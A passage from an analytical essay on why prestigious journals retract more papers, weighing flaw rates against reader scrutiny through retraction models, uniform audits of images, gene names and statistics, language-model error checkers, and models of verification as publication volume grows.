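which is 1% with two readers, 7.7% with ten and 9.8% with a hundred. More readers make exposure slightly less likely. For this reason the *n* in the detection formula has to count careful readings. Downloads and subscriptions may be poor substitutes.

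### Cokol and colleagues' model

In *How many scientific papers should be retracted?*, Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues (2007) used a statistical model to try to separate flaws from scrutiny. They studied 9,398,715 articles published from 1950 to 2004 in 4,348 journals with a known impact factor. Journals had retracted 596 of these articles, or about one in 15,800, and high-impact journals had retracted a larger share of their articles than other journals had. Cokol and colleagues considered two possible reasons for this difference, more flaws and more scrutiny.

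Their model follows a flawed manuscript through two stages. First, a journal publishes or rejects it. Then, if the journal has published it, someone may expose the flaw. A quality parameter, α, describes how strongly impact factor affects the first stage, and a scrutiny parameter, β, describes how strongly it affects the second. For both parameters, the effect is small near 0 and large near 1.

The model fitted the retraction record best with α near 0 and β near 1. In the model, these values mean that prominent journals publish flawed manuscripts about as often as other journals do, but flaws in their papers are much more likely to be discovered.

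Cokol and colleagues then estimated how many articles journals would have retracted if all of them had received the most rigorous scrutiny. They arrived at more than 10,000 under optimistic assumptions and more than 100,000 under pessimistic ones, or roughly 0.1% to 1% of the literature. The 596 actual retractions would then be at most 6% of the articles that should have been retracted, and perhaps only 0.6%. The estimates differ tenfold because retraction data can't show how many flaws remain hidden, even when they suggest that one journal's flaws are more likely to surface than another's.

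A later estimate, based on inspecting images, falls in the same range. Retraction Watch's *35,000 papers may need to be retracted for image doctoring* (2018) reports that a team including Casadevall estimated that about 35,000 biomedical papers from 2009 to 2016 were candidates for retraction because of duplicated images. That is 0.4% of the papers published in those years, with a confidence interval from under 0.1% to 1%. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, since both ranges are wide and the later estimate covers a single type of flaw. The team also extrapolated to all of biomedicine from a retraction share observed in one journal.

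The total is easier to defend than its division between α and β. Suppose retraction rates rise in direct proportion to impact factor. Either the share of flawed papers or the probability of detecting them could be rising with impact factor while the other stays constant. Both explanations predict the same number of retractions in every journal, so no amount of retraction data could distinguish them.

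Cokol and colleagues can separate errors from scrutiny only because their model specifies in advance how impact factor may affect each stage and applies the same rule to every journal. If that rule is wrong, α may be near 0 because of the rule and not because prominent journals publish equally sound work. The shape of the relationship between impact factor and retraction rate could in principle provide some independent evidence, because detection can't exceed 100% and retraction rates should therefore level off in journals with very many careful readers. But with 596 retractions spread over 4,348 journals, most journals have none, and the data are far too sparse to trace such a curve.

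The model also has no term for *w*, a journal's readiness to act. It treats exposure and retraction as one event. If readers found flaws equally often in every journal but prominent editors retracted more readily, the difference would raise β and be mistaken for a difference in scrutiny. In the PubPeer data, readiness does seem to rise with journal rank, though much less steeply than criticism does. The β that Cokol and colleagues estimated is therefore best read as a combination of *d* and *w*.

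The 596 retractions also cluster by author, so they carry less information than 596 independent events would. The data end in 2004, before publishers began withdrawing hundreds of articles at a time from little-known journals. The same model might well yield a much smaller β if applied to the 35,514 later retractions that Pesquisa FAPESP describes, many of which involve uncited papers.

Impact factor explains only about 1% of the variance in delay for fraud. This is a less serious objection, because delay reveals little about scrutiny when most flaws go undetected, and Cokol and colleagues' own totals imply that nearly all do.

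*Slaying the Undead* (Joëts and Mignon, 2025) also argues that the frequency of retractions reflects how well detection works more than how common misconduct is. Its evidence, a sample of 25,480 retracted articles from 1923 to 2023, can't settle the matter either, because it excludes papers whose flaws were never detected.

### Brembs's argument from citations

The neurobiologist Björn Brembs has argued for more than a decade that scrutiny isn't the main reason prestigious journals retract more. He compares how well a journal's rank predicts retractions with how well it predicts citations. He reasons that if prominent papers are retracted more because more people read them, those readers should also cite them more.

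In *Deep impact*, Brembs, Button and Munafò (2013) found that impact factor explained 77% of the variance in retraction index among the 17 journals that Fang and Casadevall had compared. In a sample of almost 30 million papers, it had explained only about 10% to 30% of the variance in citations at any time since 1902. They concluded that visibility was too weak an influence to account for the retractions by itself.

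In that article, however, Brembs and colleagues also used the 77% as evidence for scrutiny. They wrote that the link between rank and retraction was probably too strong for unreliable research to be the only cause, and that greater visibility was likely another. Brembs later gave visibility less weight, calling scrutiny "likely a negligible factor" in a 2015 blog post and describing it as relatively minor, if it had any effect at all, in *Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability* (2018). He argued that citations should follow readership even more closely than retractions do, since citing a paper is easier than forcing a journal to retract it and can also benefit the person who cites it. Yet the figures were about 0.2 for citations and just under 0.8 for retractions. He conceded that nobody had a strong case either way on whether scrutiny was a major factor.

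The comparison has a serious problem, because the 0.2 describes single papers and the 0.77 describes whole journals, each reduced to one retraction rate. The 0.2 comes from Lozano, Larivière and Gingras (2012), in *The weakening relationship between the Impact Factor and papers' citations*. *Are elite journals declining?* (2013) explains that the 2012 study measured how far papers' citation rates varied around their journals' impact factors. An average smooths out the differences between a journal's papers, so impact factor can predict journal averages very well even when it predicts single papers badly.

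To see how much this matters, let *B* be the variance in citations between journals and *W* the variance among papers within a journal. If impact factor captures all the differences between journals, the share of variance it explains is

B ÷ (B + W) for single papers, and

B ÷ (B + W ÷ m) for averages of *m* papers.

A share of 0.2 for single papers means that *W* is four times *B*. With 1,000 papers per journal, the share for journal averages is then 1 ÷ 1.004, or about 0.996. The same citations give a share of 0.2 when one compares papers and nearly 1 when one compares journals. The high share for journals is unsurprising, since the impact factor is itself an average of citations.

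The retraction figure changes just as much in the other direction. Suppose half of all papers are in journals that retract 0.5 per 1,000 and half are in journals that retract 3.5 per 1,000. A paper in the second group is seven times as likely to be retracted, but knowing a paper's group explains only about 0.1% of the variance in retraction, because very few papers in either group are retracted.

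| What is compared | Variance in citations explained | Variance in retractions explained |
|---|---|---|
| Single papers | About 20% | About 0.1% in the example |
| Whole journals | Nearly 100% in the example | 77% among 17 journals |

On either basis, journal rank predicts citations better than it predicts retractions, and Brembs's argument depends on the reverse. The contrast between 0.2 and 0.8 is therefore no evidence against scrutiny. This doesn't show that scrutiny is the main cause, because rare events always leave most of the variance among single papers unexplained, and citations are a poor measure of careful reading.

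The 77% is also unusually high. In the larger study by Fang and colleagues, impact factor explained only about a tenth of the variation in retraction counts for fraud and for error. Nagella and Madhugiri's strongest rank correlation was 0.31, which is less than 10% when squared. Those studies used different measures and ranges of journals, but a figure that depends so heavily on the sample is weak evidence for either side.

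Brembs also doubted the scrutiny explanation because most retracted papers come from lower-ranking journals, so people evidently pursue retractions there and editors grant them. But these journals also publish most papers. If they published 90% of the literature and retracted papers at a fifth of the rate of prominent journals, they would still account for 64% of retractions. Brembs acknowledges that the totals show only that lower-ranking journals receive some scrutiny and that their editors are sometimes willing to retract papers.

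In January 2026, Brembs returned to the question in *Retraction data are still useless*. He wrote that greater detection and lower quality are exceedingly difficult to tell apart, but still considered lower quality the likelier explanation for prestigious journals' higher retraction rates. His new evidence was about a different gap, between men's and women's retraction rates. An analysis of PubMed had found that median review time was 7.4% to 14.6% longer for papers by women. Brembs took this as a sign that reviewers hold women to a higher standard, which would help explain why men's papers have a higher retraction rate.

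Longer reviews might improve papers, but they could also result from slower editors or from demands unrelated to accuracy. Even if the explanation is right for men and women, it doesn't extend to journals. Brembs's stronger evidence on journals comes from measuring errors directly in unretracted papers, so it doesn't depend on who happened to read them.

### Rewards for cheating

The argument that prominent journals publish more flawed papers also rests on incentives. In *Two Cheers for the Retraction Boom* (2016), Oransky and Marcus, the founders of Retraction Watch, mention that scientists may overreach to get a career-making paper into a journal such as *Cell*, *Nature* or *Science*. But they lean toward scrutiny as the explanation for these journals' higher retraction rates. They point out that the journals have many readers, and they regard the higher rates as evidence that checking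 after publication works.

Brembs and colleagues gave incentives much more weight. They wrote that universities hire and promote people who publish in top journals, and may therefore have favored scientists who excel at marketing their work over equally good or better researchers who don't. If so, the rewards affect who stays in science as well as how scientists behave.

Brembs has also accused top journals of "peer-review light". He reported that the rejection rate is 92% for all submissions but 60% for those that get past the editors, a fivefold difference in the chance of acceptance, and suggested that reviewers go easy on a paper they know the editor wants. But the editors' own rejections are enough to explain the fivefold difference. If 8% of all submissions are accepted, and 40% of those sent to reviewers, editors must have rejected 80% at the start. Removing those submissions raises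 the acceptance rate of the rest fivefold, however strict the reviewers are.

The incentive argument is incomplete unless it also considers the risk of getting caught. If a successful fraud brings an author a reward *V* and exposure costs a penalty *L*, cheating pays on average when

V ÷ L > d ÷ (1 − d).

In the detection model above, the right-hand side is 0.22 for a paper that gets 10 careful readings and 6.4 for one that gets 100. For fraud to be equally tempting in both cases, the reward would have to be about 29 times as large in the more closely read journal. A *Nature* paper may be worth that much to someone about to lose a job. But the readers who make the paper valuable also make fraud riskier, so we can't tell from a journal's prestige alone whether fraud is more tempting there.

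Readers can also respond to the likelihood of fraud. *The Economics of Scientific Misconduct* (Lacetera and Zirulia, 2011) models this as a game of research and publication, in which each participant's best choice depends on what the others do. In the model, authors know whether their projects succeeded and can manipulate the results, while others can try to verify them.

"The Economics of Scientific Misconduct" presents a model in which the frauds that are detected are unlikely to be typical of all fraud. In the model, star scientists are more likely to misbehave than average ones but less likely to be caught, perhaps because readers see less reason to check someone whose projects usually succeed. Making fraud easier to verify may change the kind of research scientists do without reducing misconduct, and more active checking by editors does not always deter misconduct further. Strong pressure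 to publish can even reduce misconduct because it motivates more scrutiny.

Part of the logic behind that last result, which seems odd, appears in a much simpler game with one author and one reader. Suppose checking a paper takes the reader a week and exposing a fraud is worth 20 weeks of work to them. If more than 5% of papers were fraudulent, the reader would always check, and the author would gain nothing by cheating. Below 5%, the reader would never check, so the author could cheat safely. The fraud rate therefore settles at 5%, whatever the reward for fraud.

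The author's reward determines how often the reader checks. If the reward for undetected fraud equals the loss from exposure, the author is indifferent between cheating and honesty when the reader checks half the time. If the reward is four times as large, the reader has to check 80% of the time. The larger reward doesn't change the amount of fraud, but it raises the number of exposed frauds from 25 to 40 per 1,000 papers. An observer would see more retractions where the rewards were greatest and might wrongly conclude that the rewards had produced more fraud.

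Real readers gain much less from exposing a fraud than they do in this example, and few authors or readers calculate so carefully. But the game shows that flaws and scrutiny can depend on each other. The three-factor formula still holds, but it can't be used to predict what happens when one factor changes, because a change in scrutiny may alter how authors behave.

In Lacetera and Zirulia's model, famous scientists cheat more and readers are less likely to catch them, which complicates both main explanations. If this is right, prominent journals may well publish more fraud, as the incentive argument holds. But their retraction rates would understate the problem, whereas the scrutiny explanation implies that they exaggerate it. The result depends on the model's assumptions, and nobody can test it by counting retractions because it concerns fraud that is never discovered.

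Fraud may also have motives other than career rewards. Bright (2017), a philosopher, argues that a sincere desire to spread the truth may lead scientists to commit more fraud. For instance, someone convinced that a theory is right might regard a failed experiment as bad luck and invent the result it should have produced. They could publish it anywhere, but a journal with many readers would be the natural choice for spreading the supposed truth.

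## Audits that check all papers the same way

A uniform audit applies the same check to every paper in a sample, however prominent the paper is. Readers' attention and editors' readiness to retract therefore don't affect the result. If the check catches a share *s* of the flawed papers in every journal, it finds flaws in q × s of a journal's papers. For two journals, the ratio is

(q₁ × s) ÷ (q₂ × s) = q₁ ÷ q₂.

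An audit that misses most flaws can therefore still show which journal has more of them. Cokol and colleagues had to infer from retractions that journals publish equally sound work. An audit can test this directly, but only for the kind of flaw it looks for.

The comparison fails if *s* differs between journals, for instance because one journal's papers contain more material to check. False alarms also distort it. Suppose 6% of papers in one journal and 2% in another have a flaw, and a check catches 60% of flawed papers but also flags 10% of sound ones. It will flag 13% of papers in the first journal and 11% in the second, so a threefold difference in flawed papers will look like a difference of less than 20%.

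In a 2018 review of audits from several fields, Brembs concluded that papers in high-ranking journals are no more reliable than others and often less so. He also gave a more cautious reading, that reliability doesn't depend on the journal. The audits disagree more than the title of his review suggests.

### Duplicated images

Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, examined 20,621 papers from 40 journals. All the papers mentioned Western blots, a laboratory technique that shows proteins as dark bands. Bik checked the images by eye for any that appeared twice but supposedly came from different experiments. Casadevall and Fang then judged each suspected case independently, and a paper counted as containing a duplication only if all three agreed.

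The team found inappropriate duplications in 782 papers (3.8%). In about 29% of these, the authors had printed the same image twice, which is easy to do by accident. In another 46%, the copy was shifted, rotated or flipped, and in the remaining 25% someone had altered the image, for example by copying individual bands. The team thought repositioned and altered copies were more likely to be deliberate.

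Duplications were less common in journals with higher impact factors, although retractions are more common in those journals. The link between duplications and impact factor was weak. Its p-value of 0.019 across 40 journals corresponds to a correlation of about −0.37, so impact factor accounted for roughly 14% of the variation in duplication rates between journals.

Individual journals differed far more, from 0.3% of papers in the *Journal of Cell Biology* to 12.4% in the *International Journal of Oncology*. The *Journal of Cell Biology* was among the first to inspect every manuscript for manipulated images before publication, so its low rate may be due more to this screening than to its authors' conduct. Other publishers now use software to screen images. *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* describes how the American Society for Microbiology,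 which publishes *mBio*, adopted one such program.

Bik viewed the papers on publishers' websites, so she presumably knew which journal each came from. The team also didn't count the images in each paper. If papers in prominent journals have more images, they have more chances to contain a duplicate, and the difference per image would be larger than the difference per paper that the team found. Excluding retracted papers can't have changed the result much. Even if a journal had retracted four of every 1,000 papers, all for duplicated images, adding them back would raise its rate by only 0.4 percentage points.

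Audits that define the problem differently report very different rates. Oksvold earlier reported duplicated images in 24.2% of 120 papers from three cancer journals. Bik and colleagues screened 427 papers from the same journals and found problems in 6.8%, because they did not count images reused for the same experiment. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* reports problems in 40% of animal studies of one type of brain hemorrhage. These percentages are useful for comparing journals only within the same audit.

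For 559 of the problem papers, the team also checked other papers by the first and last authors, 2,425 in all. They found duplications in 11.1% of these, nearly three times the rate in the main sample. Investigators who go through a suspect author's other work will therefore find more flaws per paper than someone who checks a journal evenly, and retractions often result from such targeted searches.

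The audit is evidence against the idea that papers in prominent journals have this type of flaw more often. If prominent journals retract more papers over images than other journals do, the likelier reasons are that their papers get more scrutiny or that the journals are more willing to act.

### Gene names turned into dates

An audit of spreadsheets found that gene name errors were more common in journals with higher impact factors. Microsoft Excel converts some gene names into dates, so that *SEPT2* becomes "2-Sep". In *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016) used a program to search the Excel files attached to papers in 18 journals, then opened each suspect file to confirm the error. Of 3,597 papers with gene lists, 704 (19.6%) had at least one converted name. The rank correlation between a journal's share of affected papers and its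 impact factor was 0.52.

The three researchers suggested that papers in high-impact journals have more datasets and larger ones. Readers can use the researchers' figures for individual journals to check whether these papers have more datasets.

| Journal | Papers with gene lists | Gene lists per paper | Papers with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature* | 74 | 2.0 | 31% |
| *Genome Research* | 251 | 2.3 | 27% |
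| *Nature Genetics* | 37 | 1.9 | 24% |
| *PLOS ONE* | 994 | 2.2 | 17% |
| *Science* | 19 | 1.9 | 16% |
| *Molecular Biology and Evolution* | 79 | 1.4 | 5% |

Papers in *Nature* had slightly fewer gene lists than papers in *PLOS ONE* but were nearly twice as likely to contain an error, so the number of lists can't explain the gap, but their length might. Suppose Excel converts 25 of 20,000 gene names to dates. A random list of 50 genes has a 6% chance of including at least one of those names, and a list of 1,000 genes has a 71% chance. A group that publishes its complete results will make this mistake far more often than a group that publishes its top 50 genes, even if both are equally careless.

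Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, repeated the audit on papers from 2014 to 2020 with a better program. They found errors in 30.9% of 11,117 papers with gene lists. Across the 37 journals with at least 50 such papers, error rate and impact factor had a rank correlation of 0.59. The error rate was 52.7% in *Cell*, 44.1% in *Nature*, 25.8% in *PLOS ONE* and 6.7% in *Frontiers in Plant Science*.

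Some of this spread comes from the species each journal covers. Errors affected 38.6% of papers on mice but only 14.9% of those on the plant thale cress, which helps explain why two plant journals had the lowest rates. Abeysooriya and colleagues thought the number and size of gene lists explained the link with impact factor more simply than poor methods did, but they didn't test this. They also pointed out that *Nature Communications* recommends that authors provide the data behind their graphs. This policy gives an audit more files in which to find mistakes.

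These errors rarely affect a paper's conclusions. In most of the 987 affected files that Ziemann and colleagues found, readers could identify the original gene from other information, and they recommended correcting 166. The audit is therefore weak evidence that prominent journals publish more serious flaws. It is better evidence that journals in general do little checking, since anyone can find the converted names by sorting a column.

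### Statistical errors and small samples

Psychologists usually report a statistical test together with its p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. By convention, a result is significant if the p-value is below 0.05. A program can recalculate the p-value from the other reported numbers and check it against the one in the paper. If authors report t = 1.90 with 178 degrees of freedom (a measure of sample size) and call the result significant, they have made a mistake, because the p-value is about 0.06.

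Brembs cites an analysis by Szucs and Ioannidis of 18 journals in psychology and cognitive neuroscience. It found that mistakes that changed whether a result was significant were more common in journals with higher impact factors. But Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, found the opposite in a much larger sample of 45,144 articles. The error rate was about four per 100 tests in the journals with the lowest impact factors and just under two in those with the highest.

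Part of the conflict arises because the samples cover different ranges of impact factor. Nearly all of the fall in error rate that Dougherty and Horne found was between impact factors of 0 and 2, and the rate hardly changed above 2. Every journal in the smaller study had an impact factor above 2, so the two studies disagree only about whether errors rise or stay level above that point. The larger study deserves more weight on this question because it accounted for differences between 14 areas of psychology.

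Dougherty and Horne also compared individual papers, and theirs is one of the few audits that bear on citations. Papers with at least one error that changed a result's significance had an average of 52.1 citations, compared with 46.8 for the rest. But a paper that reports more tests has more chances to contain an error, and after they adjusted for this and other differences, citations no longer predicted the error rate. If the same holds for more serious flaws, retracted papers have high early citation counts more because highly cited papers get more scrutiny than because their work is worse. This finding may not carry over, however, because Dougherty and Horne studied psychology, while Furman and colleagues studied biomedicine.

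Many of these errors may not be honest mistakes. Of about 10,100 errors that changed a result's significance, 8,515 made a nonsignificant result look significant. Random typing errors would not favor the authors so consistently, especially since significant results were much more common to begin with.

Audits of sample size suggest that prominent journals do worse, but the evidence may have another explanation. A study's statistical power is its probability of detecting a real effect of a given size. Small studies have low power, and the effects they report are more likely to be exaggerated or false. Szucs and Ioannidis (2017), in *Empirical assessment of published effect sizes and power*, used a program to extract 26,841 test results from 3,801 papers. Journals with higher impact factors tended to have lower median power, with correlations between −0.42 and −0.46.

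The researchers attributed this to differences between fields. Cognitive neuroscience journals had the highest impact factors in the sample and the smallest studies, partly because brain scans are expensive. A comparison within neuroscience should avoid most of this problem. Brembs and colleagues made one across 650 studies and found a correlation of −0.01 between statistical power and impact factor.

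Better evidence that prominent journals are less reliable comes from genetics. Brembs describes an analysis by Munafò and colleagues of 81 studies that linked particular genes to psychiatric traits. Studies in higher-ranking journals had smaller samples and overestimated the effects more, judged against the combined results of all studies of the same question. Because the analysis compares studies of similar questions, differences between fields can't easily explain the result. But a journal shouldn't correct or retract a small, honest study just because it overestimates an effect.

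### Crystal structures

Brembs thought the strongest evidence against prestigious journals came from crystallography. Crystallographers work out the shape of a protein from the way its crystals scatter X-rays, and publish a model with the position of each atom. Brown and Ramaswamy (2007) scored these models on several measures, including how far they departed from known distances between atoms. Models in *Cell*, *Molecular Cell*, *Nature*, *Science* and the *EMBO Journal* were significantly worse than average. The score allowed for the complexity of the molecule, so the journals' willingness to publish difficult structures shouldn't explain the result.

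The audit supports the explanation that prominent journals publish more flawed work. It also has an advantage over the gene-name studies, because larger molecules don't automatically score worse. Competition could be one reason for the flaws, since a team trying to publish a structure first has less time to refine the model. But a model with slightly distorted distances can still have the correct overall shape, and the averages don't show how many models were wrong enough to require a retraction.

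The other results in Brembs's review are mixed. Macleod and colleagues examined 2,671 papers on animal models of disease and found that those in higher-ranking journals were less likely to report assigning animals to treatments at random. They found no such difference for blinding, in which the person who assesses an animal doesn't know which treatment it received. Of four studies that graded the quality of medical evidence, two found better evidence in higher-ranking journals and two found no link with journal rank.

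### How deeply a check looks

All these audits relied on material available to any reader. John Carlisle, the anesthetist who had analyzed Fujii's trials, had access to more. His 2021 paper covered 526 randomized trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* between February 2017 and March 2020. For most of them he had only the manuscript, with its averages and summary tables. For the others he also had a spreadsheet of each patient's data, which he could check for signs of false data, such as the same run of measurements repeated for different people. He called trials with false data "zombies" if he considered them fatally flawed.

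| What Carlisle could examine | Trials | False data found | Classed as zombie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manuscript only | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |
| Manuscript and individual patient data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |

If false data were equally common in both groups, Carlisle found about one case from manuscripts alone for every 27 he would have found with spreadsheets. But the journal sometimes asked for spreadsheets because a trial already looked suspicious, so the true ratio is probably smaller, and 44% is likely to be too high for trials in general. Even if Carlisle missed nothing in the other 373 trials, 14% of all the submissions contained false data.

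This is a reason to separate how many people check a paper from how deeply each of them can look. In the detection model, *n* is the number of readers, and *h* is each reader's chance of exposing the flaw, which depends partly on how deeply they read. Suppose that a reader of the published paper has one chance in 1,000 of recognizing invented data, while someone with the patients' records has one chance in two. Almost 700 people reading only the published paper would then have the same chance of recognizing the invented data as one person with the records.

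A large readership should therefore help expose flaws in prominent journals mainly when those flaws are visible in print, such as duplicated images or impossible totals. Carlisle studied submissions to one journal, so his results can't show whether prominent journals publish more false data than others. But they show that an audit of published papers can find few problems even when a journal's data contain many.

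### Checks by language models

Language models can also check formulas and arguments, which earlier programs could not do on this scale. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from OpenAI's GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 machine-learning papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and the journal *TMLR*. The model first looks for objective mistakes, such as wrong calculations or invalid steps in a proof. It then reviews its list, removes false alarms and marks any mistake that could change the results or mislead a reader. Checking a paper costs less than $0.50.

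The checker flagged at least one mistake in 2,481 of the papers (99.2%), with an average of 4.7 per paper. More than half of the mistakes were in the mathematics. The researchers then examined all 316 problems it had flagged in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. To see how much it missed, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If both figures applied to the whole sample, the true average would be about 6.5 mistakes per paper (4.7 × 0.832 ÷ 0.60).

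The 99.2% figure is much less informative than it sounds. With a precision of 83.2%, the checker averages about 0.8 false alarms per paper. If these were spread randomly across papers, it would flag 54% of papers that had no mistakes. Because the checker flags almost every paper, the share flagged also can't distinguish good journals from bad ones, so any comparison has to use the number or seriousness of mistakes.

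The share of papers with a potentially serious mistake was lowest at ICLR (23.8%), higher at NeurIPS (30.8%) and highest in *TMLR* (36.0%). This is weak evidence that the more competitive conferences publish sounder work than *TMLR*, which puts correctness ahead of novelty, because the ICLR sample goes back to 2018 and mistakes have become more common since then. Among papers from 2025 alone, NeurIPS had the highest average number of mistakes (5.9), followed by *TMLR* (5.5) and ICLR (5.2). Bianchi and colleagues did not analyze citations or separate the papers that the conferences had selected for talks, so their results provide little evidence on whether prominent papers have more mistakes.

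Even the potentially serious mistakes varied widely in severity. In one ICLR paper, an invalid step undermined three of the four main theoretical results. In another, the number of training steps was 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table, a discrepancy that both the checker and the human reviewer considered minor. Among the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker rated 76 as serious and the human reviewers rated 86, but they agreed on only 62.

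Results from other language models are a reason for more caution. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) describes a test in which three models looked for "clear errors" in articles from eight journals of the publisher MDPI. All three reported such errors in most articles, and the rate depended much more on the model than on the journal. A model may also check some fields better than others. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), models without access to other sources caught 47.4% of planted citation errors in machine learning but only 16.7% in astrophysics. An audit that used such a model to compare journals in different fields would not really be uniform.

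Whether a reference exists is easier to check, because checking requires no judgment about an argument. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, tried to match 111 million references to real publications. Some real references fail to match, so the researchers measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its level before language models were widely used. By August 2025, it had risen by 0.27 percentage points in PubMed Central, an archive of mostly peer-reviewed biomedical papers, and by 1.91 points in SSRN, a collection of unreviewed papers in social science and law.

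Zhao and colleagues found that papers with nonexistent references tended to have less established senior authors, who had published 27.4% fewer earlier papers than those in a matched group in PubMed Central and 62.1% fewer on the preprint site arXiv. This type of mistake seems to be less common among prominent authors. Peer review removed few of these references. When the team traced biology preprints to their published versions, 85.3% of the nonexistent references were still there.

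In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found invented references in more than 100 papers that EMNLP 2025, a leading conference on language processing, had accepted for its main program or companion volume.

Totals again depend heavily on the method. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares Zhao and colleagues' audit with one by Topaz and colleagues, who checked about 97 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in biomedical papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. Topaz and colleagues checked only references with an identifier, such as a PubMed number, so they may have missed fabricated references that lacked one.

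### Comparison with the gap in retractions

The audits of images, gene names and statistical power found that journal rank accounts for about 14% to 35% of the variation between journals, though the direction of the correlation differs. Estimates for retractions range more widely, from less than 10% to 77%, so the strength of the correlations is inconclusive.

The size of the differences is more useful. In Sebo's figures for general medicine, leading journals retracted papers at about three times the rate of a broader group of journals. The table shows how much more likely detection would have to be in the leading journals to produce that gap, depending on how their share of seriously flawed papers compares with the broader group's. The last column assumes that the leading journals are 1.5 times as likely to act, as the PubPeer data suggest for notices of all kinds.

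| Seriously flawed papers in leading journals | Detection ratio needed if equally ready to retract | Detection ratio needed if 1.5 times as ready |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as common | 1.5 | 1 |
| Equally common | 3 | 2 |
| Half as common | 6 | 4 |

The twofold difference in the top row is roughly the gap in gene-name errors between *Cell* and *PLOS ONE*. If serious flaws followed the same pattern, they might explain leading journals' retractions without any extra scrutiny. The middle row fits the p-value errors in journals with impact factors above 2. The bottom row matches the difference in p-value errors between the highest- and lowest-impact journals.

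Duplicated images allow a closer comparison, because most of the accusations on PubPeer concerned manipulated data or images. Papers in the top quarter of journals were 4.9 times as likely as others to draw serious criticism on PubPeer, yet Bik and colleagues found slightly fewer duplications in journals with higher impact factors. If their result holds for the journals discussed on PubPeer, scrutiny explains most of the difference in criticism. The comparison is imperfect because their 40 journals were all in biology and medicine and included few of very low rank.

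Small mistakes may not be a good guide to the flaws that lead to retraction. EASE's *Statistical reporting errors in psychology* (2016) summarizes a study in which half of all papers had an inconsistent p-value, but only one in eight had an error that might have changed a conclusion. An audit would also count the error in Szucs and Ioannidis's study of statistical power, though nobody would retract the paper over it. Their 2021 correction fixed a formula and raised the median power to detect a medium-sized effect from 0.44 to 0.46.

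Fraudulent papers may even contain fewer small mistakes than honest ones. Someone who invents an entire dataset can calculate every p-value from it correctly, and Fujii's results first drew suspicion because they were too neat. An honest laboratory that publishes all its spreadsheets gives checkers many more chances to find something wrong. Prominent journals could therefore have more gene-name errors and less fraud than other journals, or the reverse.

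Repeating experiments is a more important check than looking for tidy reporting. Dougherty and Horne combined 190 attempts to replicate published findings, and 80 succeeded. Findings from journals with higher impact factors replicated less often, but Dougherty and Horne judged the statistical evidence for that link equivocal. A failed replication doesn't show that the original paper should be retracted.

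## Models of checking when machines make papers cheap

Most papers are checked only by whoever happens to read them closely, not through a uniform audit. Software that makes papers faster to write doesn't give scientists more time to read them. Several recent models examine how checking changes when the number of papers grows but the amount of careful reading stays the same.

*The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) reports that the preprint site arXiv received 230,322 submissions from January to August 2026, 26.8% more than in the same months of 2025. In mathematics, submissions rose by 33.6% but the number of authors rose by only 17.2%. Mathematicians are the main readers of mathematics, so there were probably about 12% fewer potential readers per paper. The increase was larger than trends in other fields would predict, but the data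 can't show how much of it AI caused.

### A fixed number of readings

In the detection model, if a flawed paper gets *n* careful readings, each with a chance *h* of exposing the flaw, the probability of detection is 1 − e^(−hn). Suppose scientists do a million careful readings a year and spread them evenly over all new papers. Suppose also that 5% of papers have a flaw, *h* is 2%, and editors retract every paper a reader reports.

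| New papers | Readings per paper | Flaws found | Flaws missed | Retraction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 906 | 4,094 | 0.9% |
| 1 million | 1 | 990 | 49,010 | 0.1% |
| 10 million | 0.1 | 999 | 499,001 | 0.01% |

One reading in 20 falls on a flawed paper, and one in 50 of those exposes the flaw, so a million readings can expose at most 1,000 flaws on average. With only 100,000 papers the total is slightly lower, because two readers sometimes find the same flaw.

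Between the top and bottom rows, the retraction rate falls about ninetyfold, although the papers are equally reliable. It would fall even if all ten million papers were flawed. Readers would then expose about 20,000 of them, a retraction rate of 0.2%, which is still less than a quarter of the original rate. A low retraction rate is therefore not a sign of quality when few people read each paper. Kiri and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their model of scientists' incentives, that if nobody detects any low-quality research, it may be because nobody is checking.

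Real readers read some papers more than others. If all million readings went to the 10,000 most prominent of the ten million papers, each of those would get 100 readings. Journals would retract 432 of them, or 43 per 1,000, and none of the other papers, even though the prominent papers had started out no worse. Spreading the readings evenly would expose more than twice as many flaws, but concentrating them would be more useful to readers, because only 0.7% of the remaining prominent papers would have a flaw. An even spread would leave 5% of all papers flawed, and readers would have no way to tell which.

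The missed flaws do harm only if someone relies on the flawed results. *Science is a strong-link problem*, an essay on the blog Experimental History, argues that bad papers waste time and can mislead people for a while, but that better theories tend to last. American Scientist's *The Case for Quantity in Science Publishing* (2025) also disputes that science suffers from too many papers. These arguments are fairly persuasive for papers that everyone ignores, but weaker when later work builds on unchecked results. Nee and colleagues call this a "credibility debt", in which a producer who skips a check may save minutes while readers later lose hours.

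### Which papers readers choose to check

The calculation above doesn't explain how readers choose. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models that choice. Each author has a reputation, ρ, which is the probability that a paper by that author is correct. A correct result is worth *V* to readers who use it, and an incorrect one does damage *D*. Readers can do one of three things with a paper:

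- ignore it, and gain nothing;
- trust it without checking, and gain ρV − (1 − ρ)D on average;
- verify it at a cost *c*, use it only if it is correct, and gain ρV − c on average.

Verifying is better than ignoring if ρV is greater than *c*, and better than trusting if (1 − ρ)D is greater than *c*. Readers therefore verify papers by authors whose reputations lie between two cutoffs,

c ÷ V and 1 − c ÷ D.

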